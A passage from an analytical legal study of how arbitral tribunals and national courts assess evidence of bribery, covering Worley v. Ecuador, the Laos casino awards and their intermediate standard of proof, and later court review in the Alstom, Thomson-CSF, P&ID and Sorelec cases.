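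Nobody could match a particular favour to a particular contract. The tribunal held in paragraph 475 that such a match was unnecessary because it could infer a corrupt purpose from the circumstances, especially when a company confers benefits over a long period. It quoted an earlier award, *Sistem v. Kyrgyzstan*, which observed that regular payments can buy an official's lasting goodwill, so individual bribes need not correspond to specific advantages.

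The tribunal then considered the red flags together. Worley had given benefits to officials with power over its contracts, and courts had convicted Bravo, Pareja and another official of taking bribes from its subcontractor, Tecnazul. Worley gave the benefits in the same years as the contracts, none of which went out to tender. The tribunal acknowledged that it had no record of Worley making payments like Tecnazul's.

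The size of the contracts strengthened the inference of corruption. Ecuadorian law capped additions to a consultancy contract at 70% of its original value. The original contract was worth $38.6 million, and the six additions came to $147.9 million, about 380% of that amount. Worley argued that the oil sector was exempt from the cap, but the tribunal interpreted the exemption as covering only a separate 35% limit. It reasoned that additions about $120 million over the cap could have escaped Petroecuador's internal controls only through a corrupt scheme at several levels of the company, and that Worley would not have received the contracts otherwise.

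This argument is weaker than the rest. The first additional contract, for $25.5 million, was under the cap of about $27 million, and Petroecuador had awarded it before the Formula 1 race and the later favours. The account of how the officials evaded internal controls came from Petroecuador's own chief litigation lawyer. Tecnazul's bribes might also explain the contracts without any help from Worley, since a subcontractor gains when the main contractor gets more work. But a bribe does not have to succeed, and these doubts are more about whether Worley's favours won it the contracts than about whether Worley meant them to.

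### The loss of the whole claim

Worley engaged in corruption while it was already working in Ecuador, and *Metal-Tech* had left open how to treat corruption at that stage. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal asked whether the illegality was serious and widespread and whether it was closely related to the claims, and found that it was both.

The tribunal had found corruption in the six additional refinery contracts. Worley's claims also covered other projects, but the tribunal dismissed every claim because all of them depended on the argument that Ecuador had punished an innocent company. Two arbitrators held the claims inadmissible. The third, Brigitte Stern, agreed that they failed but reasoned that the treaty did not protect such an investment.

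Ecuador had also argued that Worley deliberately ignored Tecnazul's bribery, even after a public blog and a former employee raised it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, which represented Ecuador, reports that the tribunal found Worley wilfully blind to its subcontractor's corruption. Unlike Metal-Tech, Worley had to pay towards the state's costs. Hanson (2024), in *Worley Pays Ecuador $6M To Resolve Oil Refinery Dispute*, reports that it paid $6 million. Worley's parent company told the Australian stock exchange that it "strongly disputes" the corruption findings, according to ENR's *Services Firm Worley Disputes Big Ecuador Project Pay Claim Dismissal*.

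### Comparing the two records

Both states had documents from inside the company, but Ecuador's were more revealing. Egypt had mainly formal agreements and business correspondence, and people who sign a corrupt contract usually make it look normal. Ecuador had casual emails between the people arranging the favours, expense claims that it could compare with what had happened, and the records of Tecnazul's offshore payments.

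Ecuador's accusation was also far more specific. Ecuador named the officials and, for most of the favours, could give the date, the cost and who had asked. Egypt alleged that unnamed people in the ministry or the state company had acted corruptly, and it did not specifically accuse even Fahmy, the supposed friend at the centre of its story. Without a named recipient, Egypt had no particular person's bank records or conduct to examine.

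The link to an official decision differed in a similar way. In Ecuador, the people who accepted Worley's hospitality also arranged and signed its contracts. In Egypt, El Komy had access to the minister, but the gas contract also went through a negotiating committee, the state company's board and the Council of Ministers. Egypt did not show whom he had corrupted at any of these stages.

This link was also missing in *Vladislav Kim v. Uzbekistan* (2017). Uzbekistan alleged that a group of Kazakh investors in Uzbek cement companies had bribed Gulnara Karimova, the president's daughter. Her closeness to power was a red flag, but Uzbekistan failed to prove the required connection between a payment to her and the exercise of any public office, whether hers or someone else's, and the ICSID tribunal accepted jurisdiction.

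Both investors gave explanations that the arbitrators did not believe, but this hurt only Worley. Even though the majority rejected Union Fenosa's account of El Komy, he could still have been a lawful lobbyist. In *Worley*, it is much harder to think of a proper business reason for buying an official a birthday dinner that nobody from the company attended. A failed explanation is strongest as evidence when few other innocent explanations are left, as with the missing proof of services in *Metal-Tech*.

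The lack of convictions on the investor's side did not save Worley's case either. Worley told the tribunal that it knew of 18 criminal investigations of its employees, and that only three had led to charges, all of them dismissed. The majority in Union Fenosa had counted a similar fact against Egypt. But Ecuador had at least convicted the officials for taking Tecnazul's money, and it had direct evidence of what Worley gave them, so the tribunal did not need to guess why the state had convicted no one from the company.

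## Lao Holdings and Sanum v. Laos (2019): two tribunals and an intermediate standard

The choice between rival standards of proof changed the outcome in two arbitrations over casinos in Laos, though the tribunal in *MOL* suspected that it would rarely, if ever, do so. Both Laos tribunals thought it more likely than not that the investors had bribed someone in the government to stop an audit, but neither made a finding of bribery, because both required stronger proof. They still counted the probable bribe against the investors as evidence of bad faith.

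### One dispute, two treaties

John Baldwin and Shawn Scott, two American entrepreneurs, went into the gambling business in Laos in 2007 with a local conglomerate, ST Holdings. They invested through Lao Holdings, a company in Aruba, and its subsidiary Sanum in Macau. Their Savan Vegas casino, near a bridge to Thailand, succeeded, but within three years the two men had fallen out with ST, which shut them out of a profitable slot-machine club at Thanaleng. They accused the government of helping ST and trying to drive them out of Laos, and put their losses at up to $1 billion.

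Lao Holdings and Sanum started separate arbitrations in August 2012 because they relied on different treaties. Lao Holdings used the treaty between Laos and the Netherlands, and Sanum used the one between Laos and China. Ian Binnie chaired the ICSID tribunal for Lao Holdings, and Andrés Rigo Sureda chaired the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal for Sanum. Aceris Law's *Proving Corruption in Investment Arbitration* (2019) identifies the other two arbitrators, who sat in both cases, as Bernard Hanotiau, whom the investors appointed, and Brigitte Stern, whom Laos appointed.

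The tribunals held joint hearings and issued their awards on the same day, 6 August 2019. Two of the three arbitrators sat on both tribunals, and the sections on bribery are almost word for word the same. The second award is therefore not much of an independent check on the first.

The parties had settled in June 2014, in the middle of a hearing. The tribunals revived the cases in December 2017 because Laos had broken the settlement by taxing the casino more heavily than it had promised and by reopening criminal investigations it had agreed to end. By then the government had seized Savan Vegas, and another accounting firm, BDO, had found serious irregularities in its books.

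### The bribery allegations

Laos said that most of the bribes went through intermediaries. The most important was Sengkeo Phimmasone, a consultant who was the investors' main go-between with the government. The table is based on the awards of the ICSID tribunal and the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal.

| Alleged bribe | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to tax officials in 2009 for a low flat tax | Company emails; payment to the account of Sengkeo's daughter | Not proved by both tribunals' standard |
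| $21,000 in 2011 to extend the flat tax | Testimony of a consultant who said he delivered it | Not proved; the *Sanum* tribunal added that it failed on the balance of probabilities too |
| $270,000 in 2012 to stop the EY audit | Cash delivered to Sengkeo as the audit ended | More likely than not, but not clear and convincing |
| About $190,000 in 2012 to close the Thanaleng club | Payment to another consultant, who withdrew $100,000 in cash the next day | More likely than not, but not clear and convincing |
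| $575,000 to Sengkeo in 2014, partly to keep her from testifying | An undocumented loan that Baldwin arranged through a friend | More likely than not that she channelled money to officials and took payment not to testify |
| A scheme in 2015 to regain Savan Vegas | A buyer's offer that its author admitted was false in key respects | A sham, but not bribery |
| $7 million offered to the prime minister, $80,000 to a governor, and $106,000 over another slot club | Little that the tribunals thought worth discussing | Not proved |

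Laos also alleged a $25,000 bribe for a slot-club licence at Thakhaek, which the tribunals left aside.

The tribunals were rather generous to the investors about the flat tax. The agreement capped most of the casino's taxes at $745,000 a year, and according to an internal email, the "tax people" were requesting $30,000 to approve it. Baldwin testified that the phrase referred to Sengkeo and her own tax advisers. The tribunals accepted that $30,000 was a plausible success fee for a deal worth millions, and asked why Laos had never investigated the daughter who owned the account. But they did not explain the email in their rulings, although it was Laos's best evidence on this point.

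The $21,000 allegation was much weaker. The consultant, a retired hospital worker from Washington State, said he had given the money to an official but could not remember which one. His bank records showed several smaller withdrawals, including $9,000 for his son.

The Thanaleng payment had more red flags. The consultant had no written contract, and nobody explained what work he had done. Baldwin said he had hired the consultant to lobby the National Assembly, but could not say how the Assembly would close a slot club. The tribunals declined to find clear and convincing evidence of bribery and mentioned that the club had stayed open, although a payment can be a bribe even if it doesn't achieve its purpose.

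In May 2014 Laos promised Sengkeo immunity if she gave evidence about bribes to stop the audit. A week later, the investors asked the tribunals to let Baldwin lend her $575,000. The tribunals refused, so Baldwin found a friend to lend it. Sengkeo did not testify at the June hearing. The investors said Laos had been pressing her to give false evidence, which would also explain her absence. The tribunals thought it more likely that the money had bought her silence.

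### The money and the audit

Laos owned 20% of Savan Vegas, and Sanum had not given the government the financial information it was owed, so the government brought in EY. On 8 July 2012 Baldwin told his finance chief to expect an "extraordinary expense of $500,000 this week". His assistant then flew in with a backpack containing $300,000 for Sengkeo. At about the same time, someone in the government ordered EY to stop work. Sengkeo later deposited $30,000 in New York. Laos took this to be her 10% commission and concluded that the other $270,000 had gone to officials.

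Baldwin said the $300,000 was a loan to a friend who needed money because ST had cut off her income. But there was no loan agreement, she had repaid only $15,000 in six years, and he had not asked for the rest. The tribunals did not believe him. They also rejected the investors' suggestion that officials had ended the audit because EY had found nothing, since officials who suspected wrongdoing would have told EY to keep looking. Baldwin knew what was in the books and had strong reason to want the audit to end.

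Laos said that EY received the order on 12 July, but EY wrote in its own letter that it was 10 July. The cash seems to have moved around 11 July. If EY's date is right and the cash moved after it, the official acted on a promise and got the money afterwards. That is quite possible, but neither award discusses it.

The main gap in the evidence was the recipient's identity. In paragraph 136 the *Lao Holdings* tribunal concluded, without qualification, that the investors had got a senior official to stop the audit and that the $270,000 had gone to that "person or persons". It then criticised Laos for not identifying anyone. EY must have known who gave the order, so the government could have traced it up the chain of command and asked for an explanation. In paragraph 139 the tribunal made a weaker finding, that bribery was more probable than not but the evidence was not clear and convincing.

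Laos's failure to ask EY a simple question is poor evidence that nobody took a bribe, though it looks bad. A senior official who had taken the money would have been well placed to block an inquiry, and the tribunals suspected that Laos might be trying to avoid embarrassment. Laos had the burden of proof and could probably have obtained the missing evidence, which is a better reason to hold its absence against Laos.

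### Paragraph 110, applied to the audit

The investors wanted the tribunals to require clear and convincing evidence consisting of "substantial facts" rather than inferences. Laos wanted the tribunals to rely on red flags and require an innocent explanation for them. Both tribunals took a position in between (ICSID award, paragraph 110; Permanent Court of Arbitration award, paragraph 108).

Under this approach, a tribunal does not need clear and convincing evidence of every element of the alleged bribe, but the clear and convincing evidence it does have must point clearly to corruption. The tribunal identifies which elements that evidence establishes and which the tribunal can only infer. It then decides whether the allegation as a whole is proved to a standard above the balance of probabilities but below the criminal standard.

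Neither award applies these steps to the audit, but doing so is fairly easy. Baldwin admitted sending the cash to Sengkeo. EY's letter established that someone had stopped its work, and the investors' motive was well supported. The other two elements, that Sengkeo passed money to an official and that the official stopped the audit in return, had to be inferred.

| Standard | What happens to the audit allegation |
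|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | Laos proves bribery, because both tribunals thought it more likely than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence of every element, without inference | Laos fails at once, because nobody could show money reaching an official |
| The intermediate standard | The missing link is not fatal, but the tribunals must be more confident in the whole allegation than they were |

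The last two standards produce the same result here for different reasons. Suppose Laos had named the official who gave the order, and he had given the tribunals an absurd explanation for it. Laos would still have lost under the investors' version of the test without proof that he received the money. It might well have won under paragraph 110, because the tribunals could have inferred the payment from his conduct, the cash and Baldwin's false account of the loan.

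### Bad faith in place of bribery

In *Metal-Tech*, Uzbekistan had used the investor's corruption to defeat jurisdiction. Laos accepted that the tribunals had jurisdiction but argued that they should dismiss the claims because the investors lacked "clean hands". The tribunals thought this doctrine too vague to import into investment law, but held that serious financial misconduct could count against an investor seeking fair and equitable treatment, or any relief at all.

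This let them use what they had found on the balance of probabilities. They listed four acts of bad faith that concerned them most:

- Baldwin had promised to build a $25 million hotel and casino at Paksong without meaning to, which gave the investors a gambling monopoly in the area.
- He had probably paid officials to stop the audit.
- He had probably paid Sengkeo to obstruct justice.
- He had tried to mislead the tribunals with the sham offer for Savan Vegas.

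The awards are not entirely consistent about bad faith. In paragraph 225, the *Lao Holdings* tribunal found insufficient evidence that either side had acted in bad faith over the Thakhaek project, but in paragraph 279 it cited the investors' manipulation of officials there as part of their bad faith.

Bad faith probably did not decide either case. The tribunals treated Thanaleng as a private dispute with ST and found no proof that the government had interfered in the Lao courts. Sanum had already won $200 million over Thanaleng in a separate arbitration in Singapore. Laos had good reason to order the audit. Other complaints failed because the investors had never acquired the rights they claimed, or because the 2014 settlement had resolved the tax disputes. The *Lao Holdings* tribunal said that bad faith gave it "added reasons" to deny treaty protection. Aceris Law points out that this leaves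 it unclear whether bad faith alone could have defeated an otherwise good claim.

If it could, the higher standard for bribery would lose much of its purpose. Losing treaty protection harms an investor just as much when bribery is only probable as when it is certain. The tribunals also said plainly that Baldwin had probably corrupted officials, so the higher standard did little to protect his reputation.

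The defence is that bad faith did not depend on the bribe. The man who made the sham offer more or less conceded that it was a sham, and Baldwin's own testimony supported the finding about Paksong. A tribunal could remove both "probable" items from the list and still conclude that the investors had acted in bad faith. This defence holds for these awards, but it would not hold for an investor whose only misconduct was a bribe that the state had nearly proved.

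Laos also did better on costs than Uzbekistan had in *Metal-Tech*. IISD's *Laos prevails in defending its first known treaty-based ISDS cases* (2019) reports that both tribunals awarded Laos legal fees and arbitration costs. The legal costs came to about $2.8 million.

### Is the intermediate standard coherent?

The argument for the intermediate standard is that evidence of bribery is usually mixed. Bank records and emails may show exactly how money left a company, while nothing shows where it ended up. Requiring strong direct proof of every step would clear almost anyone who used an intermediary, but allowing inference at every step could condemn a company on a chain of guesses. Paragraph 110 requires some solid evidence to start from and then lets the tribunal infer the part that the parties had most reason to hide.

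However, the concession that some elements need not meet the "clear and convincing" standard has no effect if that standard means a level of confidence that the whole allegation must reach. There was a bribe to stop the audit only if Sengkeo passed on the money. If a tribunal is only 60% sure that she did, it cannot be more than 60% sure that there was a bribe. Every necessary element must therefore reach the level required of the whole allegation.

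The standard makes sense if "clear and convincing" describes the kind of evidence needed for each element, and the required confidence applies only to the case as a whole. The tribunals may have meant this, since they said that the phrase directs attention to the "building blocks" of a case. But then little about the standard is intermediate. Clear and convincing evidence already lies between the two other standards, and a tribunal can apply it to circumstantial evidence. In paragraph 110, the tribunals are really rejecting the investors' claim that inference is not allowed. They cited *Libananco* and *Rompetrol* in support, but neither award had adopted a higher standard.

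The practical objection is more serious. The tribunals did not specify which elements a party may leave to inference or how far above the balance of probabilities its proof must be. Laos could not have worked out from paragraph 110 whether it needed the name of the official, a trace of the money, or just a better explanation of why it had not looked. When the tribunals ruled on each allegation, they mostly asked only whether there was "clear and convincing evidence", so a later party cannot learn the answer from those rulings either. The ordinary standard avoids this problem, and under it the tribunals would have made a finding on the audit that matched what they believed had happened.

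### The challenge in Singapore

Because the *Lao Holdings* case ran under ICSID's Additional Facility, which handles disputes outside the ICSID Convention, national courts could review that award as well as the one in *Sanum*. The investors applied in Singapore to set aside both. Legal Wires reports that the main dispute was over a clause in the 2014 settlement. The investors said the clause had "frozen" the record as of 15 June 2014, so the tribunals should not have considered later allegations and evidence of bribery and bad faith.

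The argument concerned much of the evidence, not the standard of proof. Baldwin described the backpack and the loan through his friend at hearings in 2015 and later, BDO examined the books after the government took over the casino in 2015, and the sham offer was made that year. Without this material, Laos would have had a much weaker case that the investors bribed anyone to stop the audit. The investors would still have had to prove their own claims, most of which failed for reasons unrelated to bribery.

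## When courts looked again: Alexander Brothers v. Alstom, Thomson-CSF and Nigeria v. P&amp;ID

These three disputes arose from commercial contracts, not investment treaties: a railway consultancy in China, a sale of warships to Taiwan and a gas project in Nigeria. In each case, a second body examined the question of corruption after the arbitrators had ruled. Arbitrators hardly ever find out whether they were right about a hidden bribe, so these cases offer a check on their conclusions. In the warship and gas cases, later investigations revealed serious misconduct that the arbitrators had missed. In the railway case, judges looked again at nearly the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant.

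### Alstom's consultant in China

The French train manufacturer Alstom hired Alexander Brothers (ABL), a Hong Kong company run by former Alstom employee Guo Qi, to help it win railway business in China. According to the Paris Court of Appeal (2019), Alstom chose the company because ABL was close to decision-makers at the Ministry of Railways. The three contracts in dispute promised ABL 1% of a locomotive sale, 0.5% of a high-speed train sale and 2% of a metro train sale, or about €7.5 million in all. Alstom won all three sales and paid ABL about €4.5 million. It stopped paying in 2010 because British authorities were investigating the Alstom group and it feared prosecution if it paid more.

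ABL started an arbitration in Geneva in 2013. In 2014, companies in the Alstom group pleaded guilty in the United States to corruption in other countries, but Alstom told the arbitrators that it had no proof ABL had bribed anyone. It argued that the signs of possible corruption entitled it to withhold payment, and that ABL had to prove its innocence. The tribunal refused to reverse the burden of proof. Under Swiss law it required clear and convincing evidence, and Alstom had offered only suspicions. In January 2016 it awarded ABL about €1.56 million plus interest on the first two contracts. It rejected the metro claim because ABL had too little proof of its work, just eight letters and five emails.

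Alstom asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul the award. The court had to accept the arbitrators' findings of fact, even clearly inaccurate ones, so it dismissed the challenge in November 2016 without investigating whether ABL had bribed anyone.

### The Paris ruling of 2019

ABL then tried to collect the money in France. The Paris Court of Appeal did not consider itself bound by the arbitrators or the Swiss court. It ordered Alstom to produce documents and invited both sides to address a list of possible signs of corruption. It asked whether there were "serious, precise and consistent" indications that enforcing the award would finance or reward corruption, and it did not need to identify a particular bribe or official.

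The judges began with the proof of ABL's work. Alstom had made its first payment on the locomotive contract, about €1.1 million, based on a file with 22 notes from Guo covering 19 months. None of the notes filled a page, and twelve were between one and four sentences long. But the file also contained the minutes of a meeting in the railway minister's office and a ministry report comparing the offers of Alstom, Siemens and Bombardier. The court thought obtaining such papers was the only proven service valuable enough to explain the fee. Chinese law required the ministry to keep rival bids confidential, so the papers that best showed ABL had earned its money were also the best evidence of corruption.

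There were other signs of corruption. ABL had been dormant until December 2004 and could not prove that it had offices or staff. About 90% of what it received from Alstom went to Guo and two relatives as dividends, loan repayments and expenses without invoices. ABL had learned the scores for the metro bids before they were public, and after Guo lobbied the mayor, Alstom's consortium won despite a lower score. Chinese courts had given the former railway minister and a senior ministry engineer life sentences for taking bribes, though not from ABL. In May 2019 the court concluded that all this together met its test, and it refused to enforce the award.

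### The English judgment of 2020

ABL also went to the English High Court, where Mrs Justice Cockerill had to decide whether Alstom could still raise the allegation. In *Alexander Brothers Ltd (Hong Kong SAR) v Alstom Transport SA & Anor* (2020), she explained that if arbitrators have found on the facts that there was no illegality, an English court will almost never reopen the point.

She held that these arbitrators had made no such finding. They had not examined the evidence in detail because they saw that Alstom could not meet the high Swiss standard of proof. She gave the example of a tribunal that is 60% sure of bribery under a law that requires 99% certainty. It would be wrong to treat its decision as a finding that nobody paid a bribe. The same caution applies to the Laos awards, in which the arbitrators thought bribery probable but did not consider it proved.

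Alstom still lost, because it had possessed the same documents during the arbitration and could and should have made its case there. Its lawyer said that doing so would have been pointless under the Swiss standard, but Alstom offered no evidence of how far that standard differed from the English one. Cockerill accepted that special circumstances might justify an exception, but saw none. Nobody claimed that Alstom had hired ABL to pay bribes, and she considered bribery by a consultant hired for lawful work less serious than a contract made for bribery.

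She also gave a provisional opinion on each red flag. She thought that new companies often have only one client, and that the entertainment and other expenses Alstom complained of, €30,000–50,000, were not suspiciously large. She saw no connection between the convicted officials' crimes and ABL. Only ABL's poor explanation of the confidential documents troubled her, though she thought the Chinese government might have leaked them to encourage better bids. She doubted that Alstom had a real prospect of proving bribery.

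Alstom argued that the Paris ruling had settled the matter. Cockerill was not satisfied that the French judges had found bribery as a fact. Their test might only have reflected a French policy on how much evidence of corruption is enough for a court to refuse to enforce an award. If so, the Paris ruling does not show that bribery was more likely than not.

### A misread transcript and the Versailles ruling

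France's highest civil court overturned the Paris ruling in September 2021. The Paris judges had repeatedly relied on Guo's supposed refusal at the arbitration hearing to explain how she got the confidential documents. Wolters Kluwer's *New Developments in France on the Alstom Saga* reports that she had answered those questions. The refusal mentioned in the transcript was an earlier one, connected with the British investigation. The judges had also misread the testimony of ABL's accountant, who had denied that card receipts were the only support for its expenses. The highest court left the Paris court's test in place and sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles.

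On 14 March 2023 the Versailles court allowed enforcement. *The End of the French Alstom vs ABL Saga* (De Giovanni and El Kouh, 2023) lists eight signs of corruption that Alstom relied on and reports that the court rejected every one. The court considered ABL's percentages normal for such large contracts and the accounts in order, and it saw no evidence of corrupt methods in the metro award. It accepted ABL's explanation of where it got the confidential material, except for one evaluation report. The exception is important if this report was the ministry's comparison of the rival bids, which was probably the most sensitive document in the file.

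De Giovanni and El Kouh point out that the court assessed each sign individually and did not consider them together. Even the majority in *Union Fenosa*, which also began with the documents one by one, then looked at the evidence as a whole. A sign too weak to count as "serious" alone can still add weight to the others, though combining the signs would make no difference if the Versailles judges were right that none of them had any weight.

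| Body | What it could review | Conclusion on bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, 2016 | All the evidence, under a high Swiss standard | Not proved |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 2016 | Only the facts that the arbitrators had found | Not examined |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 2019 | All the evidence, including new documents | Serious, precise and consistent signs |
| English High Court, 2020 | Mainly whether Alstom could still raise the issue | Too late, and the evidence looked weak |
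| France's highest civil court, 2021 | Legal errors, including distortion of documents | Paris court had misread the transcript |
| Versailles Court of Appeal, 2023 | All the evidence again | No serious sign |

The courts' different powers explain why the Swiss and English courts did not reopen the award, but the Paris and Versailles courts disagreed even though they applied the same test. The misreading accounts for part of their disagreement, because a refusal by Guo to explain the documents at the hearing would have strengthened the inference that she had obtained them corruptly. The judges also drew different conclusions from the same facts, such as ABL's accounts and its lack of staff.

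Even a missing document led to opposite inferences. Alstom had audited ABL's accounts for 2004–2008, the years of the main payments, but never produced the full report. The arbitrators and Cockerill inferred that the report contained nothing to support an accusation of bribery. The Paris judges suggested that Alstom had withheld it because it might incriminate Alstom too. Both explanations are plausible, because Alstom was the accuser but would also have benefited from any bribe. An adverse inference is much less reliable when a party has two reasons to withhold a document.

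It remains unclear whether ABL bribed anyone. Given the mistake about Guo's testimony, the Paris ruling is not good evidence that it did, but the final French decision is not strong evidence that it paid no bribes.

### Thomson-CSF: the case the arbitrators missed

Around 1990, the French defence company Thomson-CSF wanted to sell six frigates to Taiwan, but the French government withdrew its permission after China objected. *The Swiss Supreme Court Refits the Frigates* (Rigozzi and Leimbacher, 2010) describes how Thomson-CSF then promised a company called Frontier 1% of the price if the sale went through. The man behind Frontier was Alfred Sirven, a senior manager at the French oil company Elf-Aquitaine. In 1991 France lifted its veto and Taiwan bought the ships for about $2.5 billion. Thomson-CSF did not pay the commission, so Frontier and Brunner, a Portuguese company that had taken over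 Frontier's rights, went to arbitration in Geneva.

The parties disagreed about whom the money was meant to influence. Frontier said it used a consultant named Kwan to reduce opposition in China, which the arbitrators could treat as lawful lobbying. Thomson-CSF said Kwan's role was a cover for paying someone who could overcome the French veto. Such a payment would have been illegal. The arbitrators relied heavily on testimony from Sirven, Kwan and others. In 1996 they found the contract legitimate and awarded $25 million plus about 12.7 million francs. The Swiss court upheld the award in 1997 because, as in Alstom's case, it had to accept the arbitrators' view of the facts.

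Thomson-CSF started a French criminal inquiry the same year. The examining magistrate, Renaud Van Ruymbeke, closed it without a trial eleven years later, in October 2008, because most of the information was classified. But he contradicted the award by finding that Kwan had played no part in the sale, and that Sirven had brought him in after the arbitration began and used a fictitious contract to make him look like the true recipient of the commission. According to the magistrate, the real plan was to use Christine Deviers-Joncour, a public relations representative for Elf, to soften the position of the foreign minister, Roland Dumas, with whom she was in a relationship.

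Swiss law allows revision of an award if criminal proceedings establish that a crime influenced it, even if nobody was convicted. Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Tribunal Revises Award Influenced by Fraud* reports that in October 2009 the Swiss Federal Tribunal granted a request for revision against one of the two companies that had won the award, set the award aside and sent the dispute back to arbitration. The usual ten-year limit on revision does not apply when a crime influenced the award. Under ICSID's three-year limit, the same discovery would have come far too late.

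This missed case is particularly worrying because Thomson-CSF had given the arbitrators roughly the right explanation, but they believed the other side's witnesses. No trial tested the magistrate's findings, and Sirven died during the inquiry, so the findings are less reliable than a conviction. But the magistrate had years to investigate and powers the arbitrators lacked, and the Swiss judges considered his findings conclusive enough to reopen a 13-year-old award.

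### Nigeria v. P&ID: what the bank records showed

In January 2010 Nigeria signed a gas agreement with Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a little-known company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Nigeria would supply gas for 20 years to a plant that P&ID would build. P&ID would return processed gas for power stations and keep the valuable liquids. P&ID never built the plant and Nigeria never supplied the gas. Arbitrators held Nigeria liable and in 2017 awarded P&ID $6.6 billion plus 7% interest. By 2023 about $11 billion was at stake, according to the New Law Journal.

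Nobody had raised bribery in the arbitration. The tribunal had a written statement from Michael Quinn, one of P&ID's founders, on how the agreement came about, but the statement did not mention that P&ID had paid Grace Taiga, the petroleum ministry's legal director. The arbitrators also did not know that P&ID was still paying her while they heard the case, or that it had obtained Nigeria's confidential legal documents, including legal advice. The Kenyan High Court had criticised an arbitrator for ignoring a bribe described in his own case file, but the P&ID arbitrators had no such description in theirs.

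Nigeria found the evidence outside the arbitration. Its anti-corruption agency investigated the agreement, and American courts let it obtain records of dollar transfers from banks in New York, which helped reveal payments to Taiga and her family. P&ID then had to disclose its own files in the English court proceedings, and these showed that it had kept Nigeria's legal documents. P&ID offered innocent explanations for the payments, including help with medical costs, but Mr Justice Robin Knowles rejected them in the High Court's *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd* (2023). He found that P&ID had bribed Taiga when the agreement was made and had later paid her to keep the bribery secret. The bank records proved that she had received money, but the judge still had to infer what it was for. That was easier than in most of the investment cases, because he knew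 who had received the money and what her job was.

Fenwick Elliott's *The English High Court sets aside multibillion-dollar arbitral award* explains that under section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a court can set aside an award for a serious irregularity, such as fraud in obtaining the award, if it causes substantial injustice. The original bribe was therefore not enough, and Nigeria also had to show that P&ID had corrupted the arbitration. Knowles held that P&ID had done so through Quinn's false evidence, the continuing payments to Taiga and the use of Nigeria's legal documents. He concluded that P&ID had won "only by practising the most severe abuses of the arbitral process".

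The judge emphasised how important document disclosure had been in uncovering the truth. Without it, the award would have looked like an ordinary, if enormous, decision about a broken contract. A tribunal may have seen no sign of bribery only because nobody had the means or a reason to look for it.

### How far French courts will go

French courts used to interfere with an award only if it violated public policy in a "flagrant, actual and concrete" way. Alerion's *French highest civil court adopts wide scrutiny of arbitral awards* dates the change to 2014, when the Paris Court of Appeal began to examine allegations of bribery and money laundering more fully. The investment cases show that French review now goes further than the English approach.

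Sorelec, a French construction company, brought a claim against Libya under the France-Libya investment treaty. In 2016 a Libyan interim justice minister signed a settlement that required Libya to pay €230 million promptly or face an award of about €452 million. The arbitrators turned the settlement into an award, and when Libya did not pay, they ordered it to pay the larger sum. Libya had not told the arbitrators that the settlement was corrupt, but it said so when it asked the Paris Court of Appeal to annul the awards. The court annulled them in November 2020 based on circumstantial evidence, including the lack of any trace of real negotiations, the minister's failure to get the required approvals and terms that greatly favoured Sorelec. Nobody had traced a payment to the minister, so Libya needed less proof than Egypt did in *Union Fenosa*.

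The Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest civil court, upheld the decision. It held that judges may examine all the evidence of corruption, even if the arbitrators never saw it, and that a party's conduct in the arbitration cannot limit the court's duty to protect public policy. That year it also upheld the annulment of an investment award in *Belokon v. Kyrgyzstan* (Lai and Mak, 2022). The arbitrators had found allegations of money laundering unproved, but the Paris court reached a different conclusion. French courts cannot review ICSID awards in this way, so the risk to an investor depends partly on where and under which rules it arbitrates.

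Critics object that this kind of review destroys the finality of awards. Companies and states choose arbitration partly to get a single decision. If the loser can ask a court to reconsider the facts, it has an incentive to allege corruption, and a party may hold back evidence in case it loses. Cockerill's rule discourages withholding evidence by requiring a party to raise what it knows at the time. Judges who review the written record may also understand it less well than the arbitrators who heard the witnesses, as the Paris court's mistake about Guo shows.

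The main argument for the French approach is that the parties cannot waive the public's interest in preventing corruption. This is particularly convincing when the official suspected of taking a bribe also controlled the state's case. If Libya's minister was corrupt, he was unlikely to tell the arbitrators, and a strict rule against late allegations would then penalize the public for his silence.

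New evidence is a better reason to reopen an award than a different opinion of the old evidence. In *Thomson-CSF* and *P&ID*, investigators found facts that the winning side had hidden from the arbitrators, and the courts could correct a decision based on deception. In Alstom's case, the French courts mostly reweighed evidence the arbitrators already had, and seven years of litigation after the award did not produce a clear answer. Nigeria would still have benefited from a rule that admitted late evidence only when a party could not reasonably have produced it earlier, because the evidence had been hidden from it. To help Libya, the rule would probably need an exception for cases where officials conceal their own corruption.

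French courts do not annul every award that a losing party calls corrupt. On 28 October 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal refused to set aside an award against Gabon. *Averda v. Gabon* (Goubeau, 2026) discusses the case as an example of dealing with corruption without annulment. Wolters Kluwer's *Irreconcilable Decisions and Corruption Allegations in International Arbitration* reports that on 25 November 2025 the same court upheld an award in a dispute between an Iranian public authority and the developer of a luxury resort on Kish Island, despite allegations of corruption.

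## What separated proved corruption from failed allegations

Tribunals found corruption in some investment cases and rejected the allegation in others that had many of the same red flags. In November 2024 the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) published a method for how arbitrators should assess such flags. The awards show what has persuaded tribunals in practice.

### ICC's three steps

A tribunal must first identify the flags. Each flag must bear on something the offence requires, so the tribunal has to know which offence it is considering. ICC points out that the United Nations convention alone covers more than a dozen corrupt practices. Hiring someone for their influence over officials may be illegal in one country but lawful in another unless it leads to an improper advantage.

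The second step is to validate each flag by checking whether the alleged fact is true and how strongly it points to the offence. A consultant's supposed tie to a minister may turn out to be a press rumour or mistaken identity. A fee alleged to be excessive should be compared with fees for similar deals from the same period, allowing for project size and the consultant's risk. A consultant who earns nothing unless the deal succeeds will reasonably charge more than one who bills by the hour. But if success depends on an official's discretion, a large success fee also gives the consultant a reason to bribe that official.

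In the third step, the tribunal weighs the validated flags together with green flags, neutral facts and innocent explanations, and asks whether the evidence as a whole satisfies the legal elements of the offence. Green flags need checking too. At a Paris Arbitration Week panel described in Wolters Kluwer's *2025 PAW* (2025), Karl Hennessee of Airbus warned that a company can have a compliance office, background checks and anti-corruption clauses merely for show.

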